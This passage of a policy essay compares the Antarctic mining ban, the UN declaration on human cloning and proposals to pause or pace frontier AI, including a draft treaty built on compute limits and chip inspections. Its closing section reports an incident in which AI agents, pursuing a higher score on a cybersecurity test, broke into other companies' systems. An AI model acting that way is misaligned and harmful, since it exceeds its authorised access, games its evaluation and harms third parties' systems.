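- Paragraph 3 sets the vote at such a conference. An amendment needs a majority of all the parties to the Protocol, including three-quarters of the 26 original Consultative Parties. That means at least 20 of them, so any seven could defeat it.
- Paragraph 4 sets the conditions for an amendment to take effect. Three-quarters of the Consultative Parties at that time must ratify it, including all 26 of the original ones.
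- Paragraph 5(a) keeps the ban in place until a binding set of rules on mining is in force. A proposal to change Article 7 at a review conference must include such rules, and they must protect the interests of countries on every side of the territorial disputes.
- Paragraph 5(b) contains the only exit. If a conference adopts a change to the ban and the change has not taken effect within three years, any party may give notice that it is leaving the Protocol. It is free two years later.

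From 2048, a review conference could adopt a change without unanimity, but each of the 26 original countries could still block it by refusing to ratify. Only countries that became Consultative Parties later, such as Ukraine, would lose their individual veto. ASOC's *Introducing the Protocol*, a guide from a coalition of campaign groups, calls this "an extremely high bar" and any change in 2048 very unlikely.

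The United States obtained the exit clause in paragraph 5(b). In June 1991 it rejected a draft that would have let a single country keep the ban in place forever, and the other governments agreed to the clause to get it to join. A country that wants to mine can use the clause only after at least 20 of the original 26 countries vote to change the ban and the change then fails to win enough ratifications. Even if a conference voted on the first possible day, no country could leave this way before 2053. By comparison, the Partial Test Ban Treaty lets a party leave on three months' notice, and Japan left the whaling commission about six months after announcing that it would.

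### How others could detect a mine

The Antarctic Treaty gives every Consultative Party the right to send inspectors to any station or installation in Antarctica at any time. Inspections have no annual quota and require no evidence of a suspicious event, such as a tremor. Soviet leaders accepted these terms in 1959, while refusing to allow more than a few visits to their own territory. Antarctica held no Soviet missile sites, and the treaty barred all military bases there, so inspectors had few secrets to discover.

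Inspectors may also examine the records that the Protocol requires stations to keep. They send their report to the inspected country, which may comment before the report goes to all the parties and then to the public. The UK Government's *UK Antarctic Strategy to 2035* (2025) says that these inspections could be improved and that the UK will carry out more of them.

A working mine would be hard to hide even without inspectors. Its operator would have to bring in heavy machinery, fuel and housing, build somewhere for ships to load, and carry the ore or oil away through sea ice. Satellites could photograph the work for years before the first cargo left. Other governments would therefore have plenty of time to respond, unlike with an underground nuclear test, which is over in seconds, or an illegal whale catch, which Soviet whalers could cut up in half an hour.

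A party that suspects a breach of Article 7 can demand consultations. If the two sides have not agreed on how to resolve the dispute within twelve months, the complaining party can take it to an arbitral tribunal, or to the International Court of Justice if both sides have accepted that court. Every party accepts the tribunal automatically unless it chooses the court, so the accused country cannot veto the case. The tribunal's award is binding, but no police force can enforce it.

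Inspections at sea are weaker. Inspectors have the right to board a ship only where it loads or unloads cargo or people in Antarctica, so a survey ship that sails from a foreign port, works offshore and returns without landing never has to admit them.

### Russia's seismic surveys

The longest-running dispute over the ban concerns ships that carry out seismic surveys. These ships send pulses of sound towards the seabed and record the echoes from layers of rock below. The echoes show how thick the sediments are and how they fold. Geologists can use these records to reconstruct the continent's history, and oil companies can use them to find where oil and gas may have collected.

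*Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* records the Consultative Parties' view in the 1970s that some research methods were "virtually indistinguishable" from prospecting. The Parties distinguished research by its procedure, since scientists had to give notice of their expeditions and make their results freely available.

Rosgeo, a Russian state exploration company, has surveyed the seas around Antarctica for decades, largely with the ship *Akademik Alexander Karpinsky*. In February 2020 it announced that it had surveyed 4,400 kilometres of new lines off the coast that Norway claims. It said the purpose was to assess the area's oil and gas potential, according to S&P Global. The company estimated that the basins it had studied could hold about 70 billion tonnes of oil and gas, or 511 billion barrels. The South African news site Daily Maverick (2024) found that a 2017 report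 by Rosgeo's polar subsidiary described the study of Antarctic minerals as "of a geopolitical nature".

Russia maintains that all this work is scientific. In May 2024 Rosgeo said that its Antarctic research was only meant to study the continent's origin and geological structure, and that it strictly complied with Article 7. Shortly before, Klaus Dodds, a professor of geopolitics, had told a British parliamentary committee of a worry that the seismic data could be "construed to be prospecting". According to Daily Maverick's *Battleground Antarctica*, he also explained Russia's position that a state can fund such research without intending to exploit what it finds. The British foreign ministry told Coleman that it had no evidence of a breach.

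The 1988 convention would have settled how to classify the survey, because it defined prospecting by its aim. A survey meant to find areas with mineral potential "for possible exploration and development" was prospecting, even if it also produced scientific knowledge. Rosgeo's 2020 announcement comes close to that description, though the company did not say it planned to drill. But the convention would have allowed the survey if Russia gave notice and reported on the work. Under the Protocol, a survey is either science or a breach, so Russia has good reason to call it science, much as Japan had reason to call its whaling research.

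The dispute grew when the ship's whereabouts became uncertain. Russia's report to the May 2026 Antarctic Treaty meeting in Hiroshima placed the *Karpinsky* off Marie Byrd Land and in the nearby Bellingshausen Sea during the 2024–25 season. Daily Maverick's *Drunk Bond villain, no passport* (2026) compared this with the ship's tracking signals, which put it in or near the Baltic throughout that season. The Estonian navy also told the newspaper that the ship had not left Russian waters since May 2024.

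The Russian report and the Estonian statement cannot both be right. Daily Maverick concludes that the ship broadcast a false position while it surveyed the Antarctic seabed. This is plausible, because an Estonian maritime official had confirmed that the ship's apparent visit to Tallinn in September 2024 was faked in this way. But a false position does not show what the survey was for. The United States had sanctioned the ship in February 2024, which gave its operators another reason to hide its location.

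The company's own documents are better evidence of the surveys' purpose. Daily Maverick reported that the 2024–25 surveys used the same methods as a 2019 expedition to the same waters, and that the minutes of a company meeting said the 2019 expedition's objective was to assess Antarctica's "mineral resource potential". According to Daily Maverick's *Battleground Antarctica (Part Two)*, Russia's Antarctic strategy to 2030 also calls for yearly fieldwork to study the continent's geological structure and minerals. Russia therefore probably wants to know what it could extract if the ban ended, but these documents contain no sign that it is preparing to extract anything now.

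The procedural safeguards of the 1970s have not resolved the matter. When Daily Maverick asked in March 2025 why the *Karpinsky* had disappeared from a list of planned voyages and then returned to it, the head of the treaty's secretariat replied that advance reporting was voluntary and up to the states. Other governments could not read where the ship had worked until a year or more after the survey, in a paper that Russia wrote.

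Their response has been mild. A British parliamentary inquiry raised concerns about Russian prospecting, and the government accepted most of its 99 recommendations on Antarctica, according to Daily Maverick (2025). In the strategy it published that December, the government promised to "challenge those who seek to undermine" the ban but did not mention Russia's surveys. In February 2026 Jim Risch, who chairs the US Senate's foreign relations committee, accused Russia of violating Antarctic law. Yet no country submitted a paper on the surveys to the meeting in Hiroshima, and none is known to have started arbitration.

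Governments may doubt that they would win a case against Russia. The text does not define science, so a tribunal would have to decide what counts, and a ruling for Russia would make such surveys harder to criticise. The annual meeting acts by consensus, so Russia could block any finding against itself there. A seismic survey also does little visible damage compared with a mine, so other countries lose little by waiting.

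### What governments gave up

Rosgeo's figure of 511 billion barrels can exaggerate what countries gave up by banning mining, because it counts oil and gas that might lie in the rock, whether or not anyone could recover it. In 1992 John Kingston of the US Geological Survey estimated that Antarctica had about 19 billion barrels of recoverable oil and 106 trillion cubic feet of gas. At the usual conversion of 6,000 cubic feet of gas to a barrel of oil, the total is about 37 billion barrels, or about one-fourteenth of Rosgeo's figure.

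Much of that oil would be in fields too small to be profitable. Kingston thought that a field of less than 500 million barrels would be uneconomic in Antarctic conditions, and he expected the larger fields to hold only about 6 billion barrels in total, which the world now uses in roughly two months. S&P Global (2020) noted that a few shallow boreholes and extensive seismic work had not officially found strong signs of major oil deposits. On land, most of the rock lies under a slowly moving ice sheet that averages more than a kilometre thick.

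The ban was therefore shallow, by the measure of Downs and colleagues, when governments adopted it. Without it, companies would probably have done little or nothing more in Antarctica in the 1990s than they did. The countries gave up the option to mine later if prices rose or technology improved. They evidently saw some value in this option, since they had spent six years negotiating how to use it and the United States refused to give it up without a way to leave the ban.

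In return for giving up mining, claimants no longer had to defend their sectors against foreign companies, and other countries no longer had to fear that a mine would turn into a territorial claim. A government could support the ban to keep the Antarctic Treaty intact, even if it cared little about protecting the environment.

An agreement like the mining ban can come to demand more of its members without any change to its text. If a company found a rich deposit that it could reach at a reasonable cost, the same rule would require a real sacrifice. The Strategist's *Undersea mining push could echo in Antarctica*, a commentary from an Australian policy institute, warns that the growing push to mine the deep seabed for critical minerals could put pressure on the ban. The ban has not yet required such a sacrifice, so its long record of compliance is poor evidence of how states would respond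 if it did.

### Banning an industry before it exists

The ban was easier to agree on because it came before Antarctica had a mining industry. There were no mining companies that had already invested in equipment there, no towns that lived off the mines and no ministry that depended on the revenue. Mining firms elsewhere might have wanted access one day, but they had less reason to fight a treaty than firms whose existing business it would close. By contrast, Kennedy had to promise the Joint Chiefs continued underground tests to win their support for a partial test ban in 1963, and Japan gave up its objection to the whaling moratorium only under threat of losing its fishing rights. Frontier AI, unlike Antarctic mining, already has large companies, customers and investors.

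Because Antarctica had no mining industry, the ban also needed no exemptions. Whaling countries insisted on a right to object because they had fleets to protect, but the Madrid Protocol could forbid reservations without losing signatories. Monitoring was simpler too, because any mine would be a breach.

Acting early is difficult because governments feel little urgency about an industry that does not yet exist. They took eleven years after the first company inquiries to agree to negotiate, and they first chose to regulate mining rather than ban it. They turned to a ban only after accidents and public campaigns had made the danger seem real. If the 1988 convention had taken effect, a few mineral discoveries might soon have given some governments a reason to defend mining.

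The ban was also easier to agree on because nobody knew in 1991 where the best deposits were, or whether any were worth mining, so no government could tell that it was giving up more than the others. Surveys gradually remove that uncertainty. If Russia learns that one stretch of seabed is far richer than the rest and keeps its best data to itself, it will know at any review conference after 2048 how much it is giving up under the ban, while other countries will still be guessing.

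## The UN declaration on human cloning

Nobody had cloned a human being when governments began to discuss a ban in 2001, just as nobody had opened a mine in Antarctica ten years earlier. Almost every government said that cloning people was wrong, but the negotiations produced a declaration rather than a treaty. The UN General Assembly adopted it in March 2005, with 34 states voting against. No birth of a cloned human has yet been confirmed, and some writers on AI cite this as proof that humanity can turn down a technology.

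### One laboratory step with two uses

Scientists at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996 using somatic cell nuclear transfer. They removed the nucleus, which holds nearly all of a cell's DNA, from a sheep's egg. They fused the egg with an udder cell from another sheep and used electricity to start it dividing, as if a sperm had fertilised it. The embryo had almost exactly the same DNA as the sheep that supplied the udder cell.

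A human embryo made this way would be a ball of about a hundred cells after five or six days. A doctor could then place it in a woman's womb, which would be reproductive cloning, or scientists could take it apart for stem cells, which can grow into any tissue of the body. The second use is research cloning, which its supporters usually call therapeutic cloning.

As Langlois explains in *The global governance of human cloning* (2017), many people hoped that research cloning would provide compatible tissue for patients who needed transplants. But people who believe that human life begins at fertilisation see little difference between research cloning and reproductive cloning, because they believe both create a human life.

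The shared step also created an enforcement problem. A laboratory that clones embryos for research has already done the difficult part of reproductive cloning, and placing an embryo in a womb is routine for a fertility clinic. American officials therefore argued that once laboratories could legally make cloned embryos, nobody could control what happened to the embryos.

### A narrow treaty or a total ban

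France and Germany asked the United Nations in 2001 for a treaty against reproductive cloning alone. That December the General Assembly set up a committee, open to all member states, to consider one. By autumn 2003 the Assembly's legal committee, the Sixth Committee, had two rival proposals for what the treaty should cover.

Belgium and thirteen other countries, including Britain, China and Japan, wanted a treaty that would require every party to ban reproductive cloning. Each country would also have to control research cloning, but could choose a ban, a moratorium or regulation. Costa Rica, the United States and 43 other countries wanted a treaty against all human cloning.

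Supporters of the total ban had a reason to prefer no treaty to one that banned only reproductive cloning. Langlois notes their concern that such a treaty would implicitly endorse research cloning. They also believed it would let scientists create human lives on condition that they destroyed them. Nigeria's delegate added that developing countries would have to supply the millions of embryos that researchers needed. Countries that wanted to pursue research cloning could not accept a treaty that outlawed it.

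On 6 November 2003 Iran, speaking for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the question for two years. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. All fourteen sponsors of the narrow proposal voted for the delay and none of the 45 sponsors of the total ban did, according to the roll call in the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning of Human Beings*. This suggests supporters of the narrow proposal expected to lose a direct vote.

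Belgium's delegate argued instead that a vote would be divisive and that further research would inform the debate, according to a United Nations press release. Uganda's delegate, whose country belonged to the Islamic group but had sponsored the total ban, replied that the matter was too urgent to wait two years. In December the full Assembly settled on a shorter delay, agreeing without a vote to take up the question again in 2004.

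### A phrase with two readings

In November 2004, facing another divisive vote, the committee gave up on a treaty for the time being. Italy proposed a declaration in place of both drafts, and a working group met for three days in February 2005 to settle the text.

Paragraph (b) of the *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (General Assembly, 2005) asks states to ban all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with the protection of human life. "Inasmuch as" can mean "because", in which case all cloning violates human dignity and states should ban it. It can also mean "to the extent that", in which case states should ban only the kinds that violate human dignity, and each state can decide which those are.

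Governments read the declaration in two ways. The American delegate told the Sixth Committee that it called for a ban on all forms of human cloning. Russia's delegate voted for the same text but hoped that states would ban reproductive cloning and leave room for research cloning. Britain's delegate knew that some countries had voted for the text because it was ambiguous, but he refused to do so because it could be read as a call for a total ban.

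Belgium tried to replace the paragraph and lost by three votes. It did add reproductive cloning to the preamble as an example of a practice contrary to human dignity. That addition supports the narrower reading because it names only one kind of cloning.

| Date | Question | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2003 | Delay the question for two years | 80 | 79 | 15 |
| February 2005 | Name reproductive cloning in the preamble | 59 | 47 | 41 |
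| February 2005 | Replace the paragraph on "all forms" of cloning | 52 | 55 | 42 |
| February 2005 | Approve the declaration in committee | 71 | 35 | 43 |
| March 2005 | Adopt the declaration in the General Assembly | 84 | 34 | 37 |

The 84 votes in favour came from 44 percent of the UN's 191 members. Britain, China, France, India, Japan and South Korea all voted against, so the declaration lacked the support of many countries with the laboratories to attempt cloning. Canada and Norway also voted against it, even though they banned both reproductive and therapeutic cloning at home. Norway's delegate saw no merit in a non-binding declaration.

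Singapore's delegate said there was "unanimity that reproductive cloning was an abhorrent prospect" but complained that countries wanting to ban medical research had hijacked this concern, according to the United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005). By Downs and colleagues' measure, a treaty against reproductive cloning would have been shallow, because hardly any government wanted to allow it. A ban on all human cloning would have been much deeper for countries such as Britain and Japan, which would have had to stop research they valued.

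The nuclear powers faced a similar choice in 1963 and signed a treaty that left out underground tests, on which they disagreed. The cloning negotiators could not make the same compromise because many objected to research cloning as strongly as to the birth of a clone. A treaty banning only reproductive cloning might still have been useful, since some developing countries had no law against cloning and would have had to pass one.

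### UNESCO tries again

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, reopened the question in 2008. That year, a working group of its independent bioethics experts recommended a binding treaty against reproductive cloning. The group decided in 2009 that a treaty would be premature, then returned to the idea of a treaty or moratorium in 2010.

Langlois attended several of the meetings and describes how government representatives resisted. The American delegation was perplexed to find a treaty "back on the table". Germany and Brazil also preferred to leave things as they were, and one expert asked why they thought a treaty premature in 2010 when they had thought one timely in 2001.

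By 2011 the experts disagreed too. Some doubted that the arguments against reproductive cloning itself were strong enough, and others saw no point in continuing without agreement among governments. Their chair refused to hold a vote because the committee had always worked by consensus, and UNESCO dropped the matter.

In 2015 the International Bioethics Committee, a body of experts, again called on governments to agree on a binding ban on reproductive cloning. This time government representatives welcomed the idea, but Langlois found no practical progress by 2017. No worldwide treaty has followed.

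### Research after the declaration

The declaration calls on governments to pass national laws "without delay", but it creates no body to check whether they do and no penalty if they don't. Several governments immediately announced that they would ignore it. Britain's delegate said research cloning would remain legal there, and Japan's said his country would pursue it under strict conditions. In May 2005, two months after the Assembly's vote, scientists in Newcastle reported they had cloned a human embryo.

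Cloning research also went ahead in some countries that had voted for the declaration. Australia's parliament legalised research cloning, under licence, in December 2006. In 2013 a team led by Shoukhrat Mitalipov at Oregon Health & Science University became the first to obtain stem cells from cloned human embryos. The American government had been among the strongest supporters of a total ban at the United Nations, but Congress had never passed one. It had only barred federal funding for research that destroys embryos, so the team used other funds.

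The research cloning that had divided the United Nations did lose much of its purpose within three years of the vote, but for a scientific reason. In 2006 the Japanese biologist Shinya Yamanaka turned ordinary mouse cells into cells that behaved much like embryonic stem cells, and a year later he and others did the same with human cells. This method needed neither eggs nor embryos. Ian Wilmut, who had led the team that cloned Dolly, soon decided to use it instead of cloning.

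### Why nobody has cloned a person

Many people expected a human clone long before now. In 1998 the American physicist Richard Seed announced that he would clone a human, and said that if he didn't, someone else would. In February 2001 the magazine *Wired* predicted that someone would do it within a year. In December 2002 a company called Clonaid announced the birth of a cloned girl. Clonaid was linked to the Raëlians, a religious movement that believes aliens created humanity. The company never allowed a DNA test, which could have confirmed the claim by comparing the girl with the person she was supposedly cloned from.

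The declaration is unlikely to explain why these predictions failed, since it came after them and changed so little. National laws are a more likely explanation. Germany had banned cloning in 1990, and Britain made reproductive cloning a crime in 2001, punishable by up to ten years in prison. The Council of Europe adopted a binding protocol against cloning human beings in 1998, but only 23 of its 47 members had ratified it by 2017, and Britain and Germany had not.

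Laws may not have been the main obstacle to human cloning, since would-be cloners could have worked in countries that had none. The United States has no federal law against reproductive cloning, although some states ban it and the Food and Drug Administration maintains that any attempt would need its permission. Many developing countries also had no ban. A few would-be cloners talked of working abroad or at sea, but none produced a cloned child that anyone could verify.

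The poor success rate in animals probably did more to prevent human cloning in the early years. The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action* reports that the team at Roslin made 277 cloned embryos to get Dolly, and that 90 percent did not develop long enough to be implanted. Many cloned animals also had serious health problems. Langlois notes that people on both sides of the ethical debate mostly agreed that trying to clone humans would be too dangerous.

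Cloning has since become more reliable. In 2018 scientists in Shanghai announced the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method. They placed 79 embryos, made with cells from a monkey fetus, in 21 females and got two healthy births. If p is the chance that one implanted embryo leads to a healthy birth, the chance of at least one birth from n embryos is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p, the chance of success per embryo, is 2/79, or about 2.5 percent, a project would need 27 embryos for an even chance of success and about 90 for a 90 percent chance. At nearly four embryos per female, as in Shanghai, it would have to attempt about 7 pregnancies for the even chance and 24 for the 90 percent chance. Nobody knows whether the rate in humans would be similar, and the Shanghai team had no lasting success with cells from adult monkeys. But unlike in 2001, a determined and wealthy group could now think of human cloning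 as a matter of recruiting a few dozen women.

Weak demand therefore probably matters more today. Infertile couples can use ordinary fertility treatment or donated eggs and sperm. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Will 'common sense' keep us from making human clones?* quotes Robin Lovell-Badge, a stem cell scientist in London, as saying, "No one's really suggested any good reason for doing it."

In *the myth of technological inevitability*, Karpf, an American scholar of technology and politics, adds that university scientists who cloned a person in secret would have to deceive their ethics boards. Once someone found out, they would lose their jobs, and their junior colleagues would never be hired again. Governments had also cut off public money, and private investors rarely pay for basic research with such uncertain results. Laws, funding rules and professional penalties therefore kept away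 the people most likely to succeed, even if they could not stop amateurs from trying.

### How the gene-edited babies came to light

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, took the kind of risk that Karpf describes, though with gene editing rather than cloning. On 25 November 2018 *MIT Technology Review* reported that he was trying to create babies from gene-edited embryos. The Associated Press soon reported that twin girls had already been born, and He Jiankui released videos announcing the births. He had tried to make the girls resistant to HIV by disabling the gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells.

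Chinese rules prohibited the experiment, and most European countries banned such pregnancies by law. The Council of Europe Parliamentary Assembly's *The use of new genetic technologies in human beings* (2017) had warned a year earlier that European bans were "not going to stop genome-edited babies from being born elsewhere".

A journalist, not an inspector, discovered the work, partly through documents the team had posted in a public register of clinical trials that same month, long after the experiment began. He Jiankui was also preparing to announce the result himself, shortly before an international conference on gene editing in Hong Kong. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and at least one had learned of the pregnancy months before the birth, but none warned the public.

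A year later a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him 3 million yuan, then about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. The court found that the team had forged ethics documents and acted for fame and profit. It also confirmed that a third gene-edited child had been born. In 2021 China made it a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison, to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo.

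The breach became known because the scientist wanted credit for it, and by then nobody could undo it. The case is therefore weak evidence that others would detect a group that wanted to stay hidden. A cloned baby would look like any other, and a DNA test could show that the child was a clone only if someone knew whose DNA to compare with the child's.

Still, large secret projects tend to leak. South Korea's delegate assured the Sixth Committee in February 2005 that his country had the strictest controls on cloning research. Later that year, a former member of a Seoul laboratory told a television programme that the laboratory's famous results on human cloning were suspect. Investigators concluded that its head, Hwang Woo-suk, had used more than 2,000 human eggs and fabricated the results. Cloning needs far more eggs and surrogate mothers than gene editing does, so more people would know about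 it. It is therefore unlikely, though not impossible, that someone has cloned a person in secret.

### New demand for the same techniques

The restraint on cloning may be harder to maintain if cloning techniques become useful for treating infertility. In September 2025 Mitalipov's team in Oregon reported that it had placed the nuclei of human skin cells in donated eggs, the same step used to produce Dolly. The team then made the eggs discard about half their chromosomes so that sperm could fertilise them. About 9 percent of the 82 eggs developed into five- or six-day embryos, but these had abnormal chromosomes. The team thought clinical use was at least ten years away.

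A child born in this way would have two genetic parents and would not be a clone. But many people who cannot produce eggs would want the treatment, and research to improve it could also make cloning easier. Langlois notes that most national bans refer to nuclear transfer, so they miss newer ways of making a clone. Depending on its wording, such a ban could also forbid a fertility treatment like this one, which does not produce a clone.

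Investors have also become interested in gene-edited babies. In 2025 the American company Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether doctors could edit embryos safely, and said it would not go further unless research showed that they could. Parents who carry a serious genetic disease have a clearer reason to want an edited child than anyone has to want a clone, which may explain why editing has attracted both a breach and investment.

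### Cloning as an argument about AI

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a temporary halt to training the most powerful AI models and argued that "society has hit pause on other technologies". Its examples were human cloning, human germline modification (changes to genes that children inherit), eugenics and gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Anthony Aguirre's *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2024) also listed cloning among the technologies that humanity had chosen not to develop, or not to develop further. Aguirre co-founded the institute, so the two statements are not independent.

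One of the letter's examples had already failed in part, because He Jiankui had modified the human germline more than four years earlier. Cloning is a better example because nobody is known to have broken the restraint on it, but this is true only of reproductive cloning. Scientists continued to clone human embryos for research, which improved the step that reproductive cloning depends on.

Some versions of the argument also overstate what the United Nations did. The novelist Ewan Morrison (2025) wrote that 84 states had voted to prohibit reproductive cloning, embryo research for non-therapeutic purposes and an exploitative trade in reproductive material, but the declaration contains no such list. It mentions reproductive cloning only in its preamble, and its paragraph on cloning leaves governments free to disagree about what they should ban.

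Karpf draws a more modest and better-supported conclusion. People who called human cloning inevitable were wrong, and the claim let them avoid explaining why anyone should want it. He thinks AI companies use the same tactic when they say artificial general intelligence is bound to arrive. The history of cloning does show that a technology can work in animals for decades without anyone successfully using it on people, and that public funding and professional rules can influence which research goes ahead.

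Human cloning is much weaker evidence that governments or companies would give up something they badly want. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) counts it among technologies that people invented but never deployed, partly because of safety concerns and taboos. But nobody has shown that cloning a person would work, and no large company has tried to make it a business. A cloned child would give a government no obvious advantage over its rivals. Each clone would also require new eggs and another pregnancy, whereas a company that has trained an AI model can copy it at very little cost.

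Aguirre accepts part of this objection. He notes that armies have not created cloned soldiers, but thinks they chose not to rather than being stopped. He adds that attempts to stop major powers from developing technologies they strongly want have a poor record. In his view, an agreement between the United States and China could work only if each had first decided, for its own reasons, not to build superintelligence.

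## Proposals to pause or slow frontier AI

No government has adopted an AI pause, and the proposals for one are still letters, essays and drafts. The best known is an open letter of March 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute cited human cloning as a precedent. The institute asked all laboratories to stop for at least six months the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, then the best model of the American company OpenAI. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No laboratory stopped in response, and no government imposed one.

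The letter asked for a verifiable pause but did not explain who would check it, or how anyone could tell whether an unfinished model was more powerful than GPT-4. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, objected in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that nobody could have used the extra time well, because studying the dangers of the 2023 models would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He now thinks models are dangerous enough, and informative enough to study, to justify slowing down, though he still opposes a pause.

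### A treaty to halt the frontier

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a far more detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles with a commentary. The institute is an American group that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The treaty would stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do so safely, which the researchers think could take decades.

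The draft defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors cannot wait for a model to show that ability, so the draft limits what goes into making one. Its main measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model:

- Up to 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
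- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must report the planned training and let the treaty's technical body examine the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal, although the technical body can make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.
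- Models that predate the treaty may receive no more than 10²³ FLOP of further training.

A simple division shows how much equipment these numbers imply:

training time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip).

The draft's unit of equipment is the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia that can perform about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second during training. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A data centre with 100,000 would reach 10²⁴ in less than three hours. The draft therefore lets people keep up to 16 H100s, or their equivalent, without supervision.

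The training ban proposed by Scher and colleagues would start at about 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the frontier. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train new ones that exceed it. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models' abilities rather than their training compute, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they set the compute limit low to be safe.

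The proposed treaty would be a very deep agreement by the standard of Downs and colleagues, because it would end work that several large companies are doing now. The Partial Test Ban Treaty let the nuclear powers keep developing warheads through underground tests, and there were no mines in Antarctica to close when mining was banned there.

### Chips, inspectors and researchers

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to move every group of chips above the 16-chip limit into a declared facility. It would also have to register the chips' type, number and location, update the register every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any of them. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction.

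Owners would keep their chips and could use them to run existing models. Inspectors would check this use with cameras, measurements of electricity and network traffic, and reruns of the jobs the operator had declared. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. They would have few sites to watch, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest features on them. The treaty's governing council could also cap chip production to prevent a country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the treaty. Taiwan could not easily join a treaty with China, so the draft suggests copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty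 but accepts international inspections through an agreement that includes the United States.

A country that suspected secret training could request a challenge inspection. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours but could refuse more than 20 such visits a year, about the number that American negotiators sought from the Soviet Union in 1960. The governing council would have to approve each visit by consensus, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. If read literally, this rule would let either country block visits to its own suspected sites. Soviet negotiators demanded a similar veto when the Geneva talks opened in 1958. Routine inspections of declared facilities would not need the council's approval.

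The United States and China could also amend the treaty by agreement between themselves, and other members would have no right of objection like the one in the whaling convention.

If only compute were limited, developers would turn to better methods to improve their models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, so developers could train it without telling anyone.

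The draft restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose models, ways of spreading training across many small sites, and the design and manufacture of AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish research that the technical body prohibited. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and be based in organisations that were hard to distinguish from AI laboratories. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to track. They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to keep the compute limits effective.

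If a country broke the rules, or never joined and tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, attack its data centres. The other members would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression.

### What the draft borrows from earlier treaties

Most of these provisions have a model in an older agreement or law, which the commentary names article by article.

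| Provision in the draft | Earlier model | What the draft changes |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on training compute | Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974), which capped underground tests at 150 kilotons | Inspectors must also approve training below the limit |
| Register of chips | Washington naval treaty (1922) and START (1991), which required lists of warships and missile sites | The register covers private companies' equipment |
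| Monitoring of chip factories | Treaty on intermediate-range missiles (1987), which allowed inspectors to monitor traffic leaving missile plants | Inspectors follow each new chip until a data centre installs it |
| Challenge inspections | Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | The United States and China must both agree |
| Promise not to interfere with national technical means | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Whistleblowers also get protection and asylum |
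| Limits on research | American Atomic Energy Act (1946), which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default | Members ban some research altogether |
| Withdrawal clause | Chemical Weapons Convention, with 90 days' notice | Notice is 12 months, and the country must give up or disable its larger chip clusters |

Scher and colleagues argue that earlier treaties show that governments can adopt such measures but do not show that the measures would work for AI. The treaties also have a mixed record. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of violating it.

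The draft's assumption in August 2025 that existing models could do little to help build more powerful ones is already out of date. On that assumption, inspectors mainly had to look for new training. The draft warned that once AI could do a large share of AI research, a treaty would also have to control how people used finished models. A year later Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. By the draft's own reasoning, a treaty signed now would need stricter controls on existing models than the draft contains.

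Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign soon. They admit that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI and the United States' lead, burdening industry and exposing some secrets to inspectors. They therefore suggest reaching it in stages. The United States and China would first make a joint declaration and share some information, then set up secure lines of communication and notify each other before large training runs, and only then negotiate limits.

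### From pausing to pacing

In the summer of 2026, people inside the AI companies began to ask for pacing, which means slowing development without halting it. The mood had changed partly because of an accident in which AI agents from OpenAI, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, broke into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its own training. He later said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to prepare.

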